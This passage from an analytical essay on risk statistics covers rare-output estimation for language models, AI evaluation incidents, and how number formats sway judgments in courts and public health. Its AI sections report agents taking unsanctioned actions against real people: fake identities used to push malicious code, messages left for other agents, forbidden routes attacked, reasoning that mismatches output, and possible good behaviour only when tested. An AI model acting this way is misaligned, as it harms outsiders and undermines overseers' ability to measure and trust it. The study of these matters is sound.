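The last row of the table concerns a different danger from the first. If each user sends one query and gets one answer, the chance of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The chance that at least one query elicits harmful output can be high even when each query is very unlikely to do so. With 100,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance is 63%. Jones and colleagues also found that harmful information could become almost certain to appear in at least one response even though no single query reliably produced it.

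They also tested whether a model would act against its operators' wishes by seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The model answered multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model before customers use it. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, or 14 points on questions where no system prompt in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one. These results are good, but the problem is easier because a bad choice between two options is much less rare than a dangerous recipe. A model's choices on a written quiz also may not match its conduct in a real task.

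Most of the chemical and biological tests measured the probability that a model would produce a specific sentence or keyword, so they could miss the same information in other words. In a smaller and more realistic check, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for the keyword anywhere in the answer. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether at least one query would produce the keyword more than half the time.

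The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which they describe as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but nobody has checked the forecasts at that scale. A line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test, and they gave no margins of error. Their test and deployment queries also came from the same source, and their simulated attackers never changed tactics after a refusal, whereas real attackers do. The method therefore addresses the limited size of a test, but not the risk of tricks that the testers didn't foresee.

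### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that n samples almost always give an estimate of zero for a behaviour much rarer than 1 in n, whether its true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20. They looked for ways to estimate such probabilities without having to observe the output. To keep the problem manageable, they considered only how often a model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be one particular token.

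One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for how rarely they would occur by chance. When the search finds nothing, which often happens with the rarest tokens, the estimate is zero again. Wu and Hilton also tried using activations, the numbers a model computes internally before producing its output. They split each activation into the part that makes the target token more likely and the rest, then recombined parts from different inputs, so that 1,000 activations gave a million combinations. This method assumes the two parts are independent, which may not be true, and in practice it tends to give estimates that are too high.

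In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) break the rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event can be reached in six steps, each with a one-in-ten probability given the step before. Their program starts with a large set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes slightly varied copies of them, and repeats with a stricter cutoff. Multiplying the shares kept at each step gives the estimated probability of the rare event.

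They tested this on very small models of one, two and four layers, with true probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9. If overestimates and underestimates count as equally bad, their method beat the recombination method on two of the models and roughly tied on the third. If underestimates count as much worse, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. They suggest that auditors checking a model for catastrophic failures may prefer it for that reason. That is sensible, but auditors should tell readers that the estimate is probably too high, or readers will take it for a best guess.

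Parulekar and Liu also criticise how Wu and Hilton compared their methods. An estimate of zero made the usual error score infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real model. Parulekar and Liu's own score stays finite at zero, but calculating it also requires the true probabilities. These methods are still far from producing a rate that a company could publish, because dangerous advice takes many tokens and commercial models are much larger than those tested.

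### Capability, conduct and harm

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. A summary by Failure First shows that the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview contains several kinds of percentage. These four results compare Mythos Preview with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser | 84.0% | 15.2% |
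| Destructive actions in a production system | 0.8% | 8.2% |
| "GUI hacking" with a neutral prompt | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Reasoning that did not match the output | 65% | 5% |

The Firefox result measures what the model can do when somebody asks it to. The next two rows measure how often it did something unwanted in a test. Mythos Preview was more than five times as successful at attacking the browser but took destructive actions only about a tenth as often, so a reader can't infer one from the other. Neither result shows how often harm follows in the world, which also depends on who uses the model, what they want and what stops them. (Turning a capability result into a probability of attack takes further assumptions, which belong with misuse estimates.)

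AISI considers conduct much harder to test than capability, because the tester has to find out whether a model will misbehave given the chance. The last row of the table suggests one reason this is hard to find out. If a model's written reasoning often doesn't match its output, a grader who relies on the reasoning could miss a failure.

Readers also need to know how many runs the 0.8% is based on. It could mean one destructive action in 125 runs or eight in 1,000. With the smaller sample, some of the gap between the two models could be due to chance.

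### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers an evaluation in which seven models worked on computer security challenges inside a simulated network, with 122 runs in total. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent (a model acting on its own over many steps) took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used false identities to press for its approval.

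Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.5% to 14.4% by Wilson's formula. The formula suits a count like this, but Hart, Michie and Cooke misapplied it to single individuals. AISI's report and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) together allow a breakdown by model.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
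| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | up to 6.6% |
| All | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The limit for the five other models uses the formula for zero failures. The overall 8.2% depends on how many runs AISI gave each model, so it isn't the rate for any one of them. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, misconduct at that model's rate would have produced about 26 bad runs instead of 10.

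Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents, along with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. So some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may have gone wrong partly because an earlier one did. AISI also counted 19 separate unsanctioned actions, but most came from a single line of activity by one agent, so dividing 19 by 122 would not give a meaningful rate.

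The rate may not hold outside the test conditions. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It had no real-time monitoring system and did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. The two models were not on sale in the configurations it tested. The figures therefore don't show how much of the behaviour the filters, closer monitoring or clearer instructions would have prevented, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

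Some tasks were also faulty. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the instructions sometimes forbade the intended solution, and that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. (AISI counted these ten runs separately from the ten above.) Faulty tasks don't explain all the unsanctioned actions, since an agent also took them in some runs where the intended solution was available.

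AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real-world harm. By the formula for zero failures, ten bad runs without harm are compatible with harm in up to 26% of such runs. The outcome also depended on people outside the test. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and AISI says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. With a less careful reviewer, the same model could have had a higher harm rate.

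### One behaviour, many rates

Later studies of the same incident produced much higher percentages. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from a particular point in the record of the most serious run, and that it began the attack in 83% of the replays. Three other models did so in 0 to 13%. These are conditional rates, because every replay starts from a situation that most runs may never reach. If 5% of runs got that far, an 83% chance of attacking from there would add about 4 percentage points to the overall rate. The replays are better suited to comparing models than to estimating the overall rate, because each model starts from the same situation.

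Anthropic has since tested a newer model, Mythos 5.1, in simulations. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* gives the rate of severely harmful actions as about 30%, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed to newer models' better results on such tests, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test.

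If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured failure rate may understate how often it will misbehave in real use. Suppose a model recognises a test in 60% of runs and behaves perfectly in all of them. A measured rate of 30% would then mean that it misbehaved in 75% of the remaining runs. Repeating the test more times would narrow the interval around 30% but would not reveal the higher rate. Failure First's summary of the Mythos Preview card lists a figure of about 29% for awareness of being tested that the model did not state, which is some reason to take this possibility seriously.

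A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the incident in simulated versions of AISI's test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems sound, since the original incident involved real people.

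Anthropic's search for similar cases shows how much a rate depends on its denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests that were wrongly connected to the internet. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have got online, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. It later found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious, so the rate for all four incidents is about 1 in 120 million.

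The second rate is more than 2,000 times lower, although the models had not become any safer between the two searches. Most of the added transcripts came from a much wider range of work, where a model may have had no chance to reach an outside system. The smaller denominator is more useful for estimating how often a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity, though it is still imperfect. In the larger search, a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, but a web address in a transcript doesn't prove that the model was online.

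## How the way a number is written changes how it is read

Anthropic's two rates, 1 in 47,000 and 1 in 120 million, differ because the company divided by different numbers of transcripts. But readers can also respond differently to a single rate when only its wording changes. Experienced clinicians, for example, can treat a patient differently depending on whether they read "20% likely" or "20 out of 100."

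### "20% likely" and "20 out of 100"

In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) studied how forensic psychologists and psychiatrists judge patients leaving hospital. They mailed questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 people replied. Clinicians read other experts' risk estimate for a patient, Mr Jones, and decided whether to discharge him. When the estimate was written as a 20% chance that patients like him would commit a violent act, 21% of the clinicians refused to discharge him. When it was written as 20 out of every 100 patients like him, 41% refused.

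These were decisions on paper, with no real patient and nobody to blame afterwards, so the shares refusing discharge could be quite different in a working hospital. The gap between those shares is harder to dismiss, because nothing about Mr Jones or his risk had changed.

When clinicians made the estimate themselves, the frequency format (a count out of a total) had the opposite effect. Those who answered with a frequency gave lower estimates, on average, than those who answered with a probability. But at any given estimate, they considered the patient a higher risk. Both results would make sense if clinicians start with a rough sense of how dangerous a patient is and then pick a number to match it. Because a given estimate feels larger as a frequency, they would pick a lower one in that format.

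### Four ways to write the risk of dying from COVID-19

A later British study, *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021), compared more formats and included smaller risks. It consisted of four online surveys with 5,520 people in June and July 2020. In one experiment, people imagined receiving an estimate of their own risk of dying if they caught the virus. Each person saw five risks, from 0.1% to 20%, all in the same format, and rated them on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk". The slider showed no numbers, but the software recorded its position as a score from 0 to 100.

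| Format | A 5% risk in this format | Average rating compared with the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | – |
| x in 100 | 5 in 100 | about 10 points higher |
| x in 1,000 | 50 in 1,000 | about 13 points higher |
| 1 in x | 1 in 20 | about 30 points higher |

These averages apply to the four risks from 1% to 20%. At 0.1% the order was the same, but the format explained only about 6% of the variation in ratings, compared with 12 to 17% at the higher levels. Perhaps most people put such a small risk near the bottom of the slider however it is written. The experiment did not test risks below 0.1%, so it is weak evidence about how people would read a rate such as 1 in 47,000.

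In another of the surveys, people saw a 12% risk marked on a vertical scale, written either as 12% or as 120 out of 1,000. The average rating was 36 for the percentage and 43 for the frequency. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the frequency would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the format made no difference. Freeman and colleagues describe the effects in their study as generally small, but say that even small effects matter when a message reaches a whole population.

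They also found the same reversal as Slovic and colleagues. When people read descriptions of five individuals and estimated each one's risk of dying, their estimates were highest as percentages, lower out of 100 and lowest out of 1,000. An expert who answers in percentages will therefore tend to give a relatively high number, and a press officer who rewrites it as a count out of 1,000 before publishing it will make it look higher still.

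### The scale an expert answers on

The options on a questionnaire can change an expert's estimate even more than the choice between percentages and frequencies. In the second experiment in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, 137 forensic clinicians read about eight fictional patients and judged how likely each was to harm someone within three years. About half of them chose from eleven options, spaced evenly from 0% to 100%. The others chose from thirteen, with several small values at the bottom and "greater than 40%" at the top. The clinicians also decided whether each patient was dangerous, and whether to force the patient into hospital treatment if he or she refused it.

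| | Evenly spaced scale | Scale with more small values |
|---|---|---|
| Options up to 10% | 0%, 10% | under 1 in 1,000, 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% |
| Average judged probability of harm | 41% | 19% |
| Judgments of "dangerous" | 33% | 33% |
| Judgments in favour of forced treatment | 35% | 35% |
| "Dangerous" among patients given exactly 20% | 2% | 53% |

(The researchers counted "greater than 40%" as 70% when they calculated the average.)

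The clinicians' opinions of the patients were therefore much the same in both groups, although the probabilities they gave differed by a factor of two. The two groups ranked the patients in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99 between their average answers. The clinicians seem to have chosen their answers by position on the scale. On the evenly spaced scale, 20% is the third of eleven options, so it looks like a low answer. On the other scale it is the eighth of thirteen, so a clinician who wanted to express moderate concern would choose it.

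A court that hears "20%" from an expert therefore can't tell what the expert believes about the patient without knowing how the expert arrived at the number. Slovic and Monahan concluded that clinicians' numerical estimates could be trusted only to rank patients. They still didn't want courts to go back to a bare verdict of "dangerous", because it should matter to a judge whether a patient's probability of violence is 27% or 52%. Those were the average estimates for one of the eight patients on the two scales. They recommended basing probabilities on actuarial studies instead. This would remove the problem of the response scale, but the evaluator would still have to choose a reference class, as with the Static-99R.

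In the 2000 study, adding small values to the scale still lowered clinicians' estimates when Slovic and colleagues used summaries of actual cases, taught some clinicians how to make such judgments, and asked some for frequencies instead of probabilities. This addressed the objection that clinicians might do better with real patients or some training in probability. The effect was even larger among students in the earlier research, whose average estimate fell from 44% to 12%. The students also became somewhat less likely to call patients dangerous or to want them treated by force.

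### Pictures in the mind

A risk of violence can seem greater when it is written as "20 out of 100 patients" than as "a 20% chance". Slovic and colleagues thought this was because frequencies brought more frightening images to mind. A percentage is abstract, but a clinician who reads about 20 violent patients can picture some of them attacking people.

Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002), in *Communicating violence risk*, tested this explanation with 226 psychologists who had a professional interest in forensic work. They varied the format of the number and how vividly the violence was described. If images were responsible, a vivid description should have the same effect as a frequency, since it also makes the harm easier to picture. Only the psychologists who worked in forensic facilities became more cautious about managing the patient's risk, and they did so in response to both the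 frequency and the vivid description.

This evidence for the explanation is mixed. Both effects appeared in one group and neither appeared in the other, as we would expect if they had the same cause. But if frequencies are simply easier to picture, they should have affected psychologists everywhere. Staff in forensic facilities may have more memories of violent patients to draw on, or more reason to fear the consequences of a bad release. Either could explain the difference, but so could chance, and another study would have to test whether the pattern holds.

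The COVID-19 research raises further doubts about this explanation. In interviews, seven of the 14 people who discussed the formats said frequencies were hard to understand. One of them preferred percentages because 190 out of 1,000 was "hard to imagine". If frequencies evoke frightening images, they should also make people more worried, but people who saw 120 out of 1,000 were not significantly more worried than those who saw 12% (4.3 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale). The difference was in the expected direction and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, so the result doesn't rule out the explanation.

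### Neglecting the denominator

Another explanation is denominator neglect, the tendency to focus on the number of people harmed and pay too little attention to the total they come from. In *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994) demonstrated it by offering people money for drawing a red jelly bean from a bowl. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans out of 100 over a bowl with 1 out of 10. Some said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. In *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%*, Yamagishi (1997) found that people judged cancer riskier when it was described as killing 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when it was described as killing 24.14 out of 100.

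A writer can make the same rare harm seem much more or less likely by changing how its probability is written. A risk of 0.1% can also be written as 1 in 1,000, 100 in 100,000 or 1,000 in a million, and someone who looks only at the first number will think each version is a larger risk than the one before.

Denominator neglect explains only part of the pattern in the COVID-19 study. It predicts that 50 in 1,000 should seem riskier than 5 in 100, and it did. But "5%" and "5 in 100" both show the number 5, and people rated the second about 10 points higher. The highest ratings were for "1 in 20", the format with the fewest victims. At 1% and 20%, the difference in ratings between counts out of 100 and out of 1,000 was not statistically significant, even though one count was ten times the other.

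The imagery explanation fits "1 in 20" better than 50 in 1,000. One victim is easy to picture, and a reader may imagine being that person, but a crowd of 1,000 is harder to picture than a group of 100. There may therefore be more than one cause. Someone who has to publish a number probably only needs to know that "1 in x" raised perceived risk the most.

### When the format stops mattering

Freeman and colleagues also varied the context given with the number. With no context, people rated frequencies higher than percentages at all five levels of risk. When the researchers added the risks for men of different ages, the difference was significant only for the 1% risk. When they added a description of a person whose age and health suited the risk, the difference was not significant at any level.

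This could mean that format matters less in court than in a questionnaire, because a judge usually knows a good deal about the person. But context can also outweigh the number. When the researchers deliberately gave some people descriptions that did not fit the stated risk, those people rated a 0.1% risk for an 85-year-old man with diabetes and a heart condition as higher than a 20% risk for a healthy 30-year-old.

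That looks like a serious error, though some of these people may not have believed the numbers. Anyone who knew that COVID-19 was much more dangerous for the old had good reason to suspect a mistake. A parole board could likewise doubt a low risk score for a man with a frightening record. In that case, repeating the score in a different format is unlikely to help, and the expert would do better to explain why the record matters less than it seems to.

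There is also evidence that a number can help people who already have a case history. *Communicating Violence Risk Information to Forensic Decision Makers* describes an experiment in which 60 experienced forensic clinicians made decisions about a relatively high-risk man and a relatively low-risk one. In the experiment, stating the likelihood of violence in a summary improved the communication of risk.

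### Chance of harm, chance of no harm

A 26% risk is also a 74% chance that the harm will not happen. Psychologists call the choice between these descriptions framing. In the earlier example, the official used framing by talking about the people who would offend, and the defence lawyer did so by talking about the 93% who would not.

In *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions* (Scurich and John, 2011), people read an actuarial estimate of a mentally ill person's risk of violence and decided whether to confine that person in hospital. They generally chose confinement when the estimate was written as a 26% probability of violence, but release when the same risk was written as a 74% probability of no violence. The effect was strongest for moderate risks.

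The COVID-19 study found much less of an effect. In its largest experiment, some people saw the share of patients like them who would survive, and others saw the share who would die. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found no significant difference in any of their planned comparisons, which covered perceived risk, worry, clarity of communication and concern about activities such as eating in a restaurant. Without the correction, people who saw survival rates were a little less concerned about risky activities (4.6 compared with 4.9 out of 7). The researchers acknowledge that such a strict correction may have hidden real effects.

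The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Scurich and John asked people to decide whether to confine or release someone, and a slight change in how a person sees a moderate risk can change a decision that was already close. A very small risk is usually far from the point where anyone would act, so the same slight change makes no difference. Three of the four risks in the COVID-19 experiment were 2% or lower.

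Everyone in that experiment also had to report how many people out of 10,000 would die or survive, with the answer still on the screen. In an exploratory analysis, the odds of a correct answer were about half as high for people shown the survival rate as for those shown the equivalent death rate. So stating only the chance of no harm can make a message harder to understand without reliably making it more reassuring. A court report can give both numbers, for example that about 26 of every 100 similar patients became violent and 74 did not.

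### Why small ranges look precise

A single value such as 1% does not show how much evidence supports it. A range can show some of this, but people may not read it as its author intends. In the COVID-19 experiment, each estimate came with a range.

| Estimate | Range shown | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 to 0.03% | 3 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% to 0.3% | 3 |
| 2% | 1% to 3% | 1.5 |
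| 20% | 11% to 23% | 1.15 |

People considered the 2% and 20% estimates more uncertain than the two smaller ones. That is correct if uncertainty means the width of the range in percentage points. In proportion to the estimate, though, the smaller risks were much more uncertain. The top of the range is thirty times the bottom for the 0.1% estimate, but about twice the bottom for the 20% estimate.

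For rare harms, the difference between 0.01% and 0.3% can decide whether a precaution is worth taking. A reader who notices only that both numbers are tiny could think the estimate is precise. Stating the ratio as well would probably help, for instance by saying that the true risk could be three times the best estimate, although the experiment did not test this.

Many people are not very interested in the range. Some of the people Freeman and colleagues interviewed called it superfluous and seemed to assume that any such estimate was uncertain. When survey participants were asked what information they wanted, they ranked uncertainty below advice on reducing the risk and an explanation of how the score was calculated.

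Ellermann, McDowell and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying content to improve risk assessment communications within the Risk Profile*, found a similar split when they redesigned the summaries that Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment publishes about hazards in food and consumer products. Officials who manage risks wanted to know about the quality of the evidence, but members of the public found this less relevant. The groups were small (eight officials and 18 members of the public), but the results suggest that a range belongs in a report for decision-makers even if a leaflet for the public can omit it.

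### Drawing a risk that is almost too small to see

Graphs are often used to avoid the problems with numbers, but they suit large risks better than small ones. A popular design shows 100 or 1,000 small figures and colours in those who come to harm. Showing a risk of 1 in 10,000 this way takes 10,000 figures, with one coloured in. Bar charts have a similar problem, because a bar for 0.01% is invisible on a scale that goes up to 100%. Showing only the bottom of the scale makes the bar visible but leaves out the people who come to no harm. Studies of both figure charts and bar charts have found that people misinterpret graphs that omit this group.

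Dolan and Iadarola (2008), in *Risk communication formats for low probability events*, tried to address this problem by putting a complete graph next to a magnified view of its smallest part. Their example was a cancer that affects 53 in 1,000 people without screening, 38 with one screening programme and 29 with another. They showed 29 volunteers a bar chart and a set of icons, both in this style, and a flow diagram of the numbers. The volunteers also saw each possible pair of these three formats. They preferred every pair to any single format, and liked the bar chart with the flow diagram most.

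Dolan and Iadarola acknowledge that people can like a graph without understanding it. At least two earlier studies had found that the format people preferred was not always the most effective. Dolan and Iadarola's volunteers saw only risks of about 3 to 5%, which are lower than the 20% or more used in most previous research on graphs but still large compared with the probability of many serious harms.

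Another way to fit large and small risks on one graph is a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the risk by ten. Freeman and colleagues found no significant difference between this and an ordinary linear scale in perceived risk, worry, understanding or trust, although they had expected the logarithmic scale to make a 12% risk look larger by moving its marker up the page. In earlier interviews, however, 21 of the 29 people who discussed the logarithmic scale found it confusing or thought it misrepresented the risks, and one complained that the 12% had been "manipulated to look higher".

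The experiment was also meant to test a risk of 0.1%, where a logarithmic scale would be most useful, but the researchers could not analyse those results because some people had seen a faulty graphic. They recommend a linear scale that stops at the highest risk anyone is likely to face, with a description of the sort of person who faces it. This works for COVID-19, where estimated risks of death rarely exceed 30%, but it would work less well for risks ranging from one in a million to one in ten.

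Graphs that show how a person's risk compares with the rest of the population can also mislead. Some interviewees who read that 75% of people had a higher risk than they did thought their own risk was 75%.

### Choosing a format

Experiments in which people rate a risk on a slider can show that the format of the number changes their ratings. They can't show which format produces the right rating, because nobody knows where on the slider a 5% risk of death belongs. Choosing a format requires another test, such as whether people can repeat the number correctly or whether different readers understand it in the same way.

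People who saw 12% found it slightly easier to understand than people who saw 120 out of 1,000, and at risks of 5% and below, ratings of percentages varied less from person to person than ratings of frequencies. But very small percentages are easy to misread. When Freeman and colleagues asked people to repeat the percentage in front of them, the odds of a correct answer were about three times as high for 2% as for 0.01%. Their answers showed no such overall pattern when they reported the count out of 10,000. This gives some support to the researchers' advice to lead with a percentage and add the count out of 10,000. But all the displays in their last experiment included both, so they did not test the pair against a percentage alone.

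The difference between how people rated small risks written as percentages and as frequencies did not depend on their numeracy, although less numerate people gave higher ratings than others did. Experts writing for other experts therefore have no obvious reason to assume that format won't affect how their numbers are read.

Advice for courts also favours using more than one format. *Communicating violence risk during testimony* (2019) tested several ways of presenting a hypothetical defendant's risk to 155 people who had served on criminal juries. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* summarises the lesson for expert witnesses as giving the data in multiple formats, together with a plan for managing the risk, so that jurors do not overestimate it. (Verbal risk categories were among the things jurors had to judge, and they raise problems of their own.)

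Giving a probability in more formats can make it harder to understand. Dolan and Iadarola cite a study by Sheridan and colleagues in which patients understood a combination of text formats less well than several of the formats on their own. A percentage with one matching count seems a reasonable compromise. Listing every possible version could leave jurors unsure whether the figures all describe the same risk.

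A writer comparing several risks should use the same denominator throughout, whatever the format. Readers can compare 500 in 10,000 with 40 in 10,000 directly, but with "1 in 20" and "1 in 250" they have to remember that the larger number means the smaller risk. The evidence against "1 in x" is probably the clearest in this research, because that format raised perceived risk by far the most.

Frequencies can still help explain how several probabilities combine, which is a different task from judging the size of one number. Flow diagrams with counts of people have helped patients understand how a positive test result changes the risk of disease. A table of 10,000 people makes false positives easier to follow because it also shows how probabilities combine.

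### From percentages to headcounts

In October 2025 OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations*, which estimates how often people in distress use ChatGPT and gives the results as percentages of weekly users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so journalists could easily convert the percentages into numbers of people.

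| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Out of 10,000 users | Out of 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 15 | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 7 | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 15 | 1.2 million |

OpenAI called such conversations extremely rare. TechCrunch's headline was that over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide every week, and WIRED's was that hundreds of thousands of users may show signs of a manic or psychotic crisis. All three statements are consistent with the table. But unlike the formats in the COVID-19 experiments, a headcount leaves out the denominator, so a reader who sees only "over a million" cannot tell whether that is one user in ten or one in 670.

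The percentage alone also sways readers by making the problem look negligible, and a company has an obvious interest in that. The BBC quoted Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, as saying that 0.07% sounds small but can be quite a few people among hundreds of millions of users. Whether the count or the percentage is more useful depends on the question. Someone planning a crisis service needs to know how many people might call, while a parent wondering about one teenager would learn more from a rate, preferably one for teenagers.

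The press versions also changed the description of what OpenAI had measured. "Talk about suicide" is much broader than explicit indicators of planning or intent. It would cover a student writing an essay on the subject or someone grieving a friend's suicide, so the number of people who talk to ChatGPT about suicide is probably higher than 1.2 million. The Guardian's headline stayed closer to OpenAI's category but was more definite, reporting that more than a million users a week show suicidal intent, while WIRED kept the "may". The Guardian also credited the estimate to OpenAI, which had published only the percentage.

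OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of suicidal planning depends on a system for detecting distress in conversations. OpenAI warned that with events this rare, small differences in measurement could change the results significantly. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.05% of the users who showed no such signs, those mistakes would account for about 400,000 of the 1.2 million. The system could also miss people who never state their intentions openly, which would make the estimate too low. Writing "1.2 million" instead of "0.15%" can make a rough estimate sound like a count of known individuals, even though it adds no evidence.

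Readers can also easily lose track of the time period. If 1.2 million people showed these signs each week for a year, the yearly total could range from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to 62 million, if they were different people each week. OpenAI's weekly percentage does not show which total is closer to the truth, so nobody can turn it into a yearly risk for a single user.

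## What happens when words and categories replace the number

Experts often describe a risk in words instead of giving a probability. For example, a psychologist might tell a court that a man is "high risk", or an AI developer might call the danger from a new model "very low". These labels are risk categories, and each stands for a range of scores or probabilities. Scurich (2018) notes in *The case against categorical risk estimates* that judges and practitioners both prefer categories to numbers. The two most commonly used forensic instruments, the HCR-20 and the Static-99, also require evaluators to use categories.

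The preference is easy to understand, because a juror who hears that 15% of similar men reoffended may not know whether that is a lot when she has never seen another case. If she hears "high" instead, she has an answer to that question but doesn't learn the rate. Similarly, a judge who sees the violence flag in the Public Safety Assessment doesn't learn from it how often police later arrest flagged people for violence.

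A category also groups together people with different risks. Suppose a tool labels any risk of 10% or more "high", and that of the 100 people in this group, 90 have a risk of 11% and ten have a risk of 50%. The group's average is about 15%, although nobody in it has that risk. A man with a risk of 9% is labelled "moderate", although his risk is only two percentage points below that of the 90, while theirs is 39 points below that of the other ten. If treatment then cuts one man's risk from 50% to 15%, his label stays the same, and a parole board that sees only labels will think nothing has changed.

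The word "high" can also influence the decision. It suggests that the risk is high enough to act on, and listeners at a hearing about confinement will naturally assume the action is confinement. But a 15% risk of violence could be too high for a job in a school and still be far too low to justify locking someone up. Whoever set the 10% cutoff may have had a different purpose from the court's.

### Jurors who could not use the rates

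*The Communication of Risk to Legal Decision-Makers* (2024) notes that psychologists have studied how to assess risk much more than how courts understand the results. Most of the experiments on categories are small. Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* describes one, published in 2014, in which Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues gave 211 people who had reported for jury duty a tutorial on the Static-99R and an account of a sexual offender and his crimes. Some read that he had scored 1, and others that he had scored 6.

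Each person also read what the score meant in one of three formats: a category, such as low or high; a relative risk, which compared the man with other sexual offenders; or the share of men with his score who had reoffended. People then rated, from 1 to 6, how likely he was to commit another sexual offence within five years, how dangerous he was to the community, and how strongly they supported the strictest and most expensive supervision. The researchers combined the three answers into a single rating.

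People who read a category gave the man with the high Static-99R score clearly higher ratings than the man with the low score. Among people who read relative risks, the difference was small and not significant. People who read reoffending rates gave the two men nearly identical ratings.

At least part of the advantage of categories came from the high scorer, whom people rated notably higher after reading a category than after reading either kind of statistic. In every format, people who read about the low scorer tended to say that the Static-99R results were unimportant and hard to understand, especially if they had read a category or a relative risk. It is strange that they found the category hard to understand, since "low risk" is a simple phrase.

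Varela and colleagues suggest that the low-risk message was hard to believe. Nearly everyone in the experiment, whatever they had read, said that the man would probably reoffend within five years. A juror who assumes that most sexual offenders reoffend will find a low score surprising and can easily dismiss it as unconvincing or confusing. If this is right, a defence expert presenting a low score has a harder job than a prosecution expert presenting a high one, and changing the format will not remove that disadvantage.

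*Same Score, Different Audience, Different Message* (2023) later adapted the study for 166 people recruited from the wider population, using newer Static-99R norms, and did not find the same effect of format. The man's risk level affected participants' ratings, but the format did not, nor did it significantly change how closely the ratings followed his risk level.

Neither result is strong enough to refute the other. If Varela and colleagues divided people evenly among their six versions, about 35 people read each one. The same design would leave about 28 per version in the later study. With groups that small, a study can easily miss a moderate effect or find a misleading one by chance. The newer norms may also have changed the rates that people read.

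Results might also vary because the people judging the risk differ. The later study measured how much people enjoyed thinking hard, how authoritarian they were and what they thought of sex offenders. With these measures added, the researchers could explain 34% of the variation in ratings, up from 9%. People's attitudes to sex offenders also changed how they responded to the risk level. An expert witness can't know any of this about the jury, so the researchers recommend presenting the risk in several ways.

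### From ratings to verdicts

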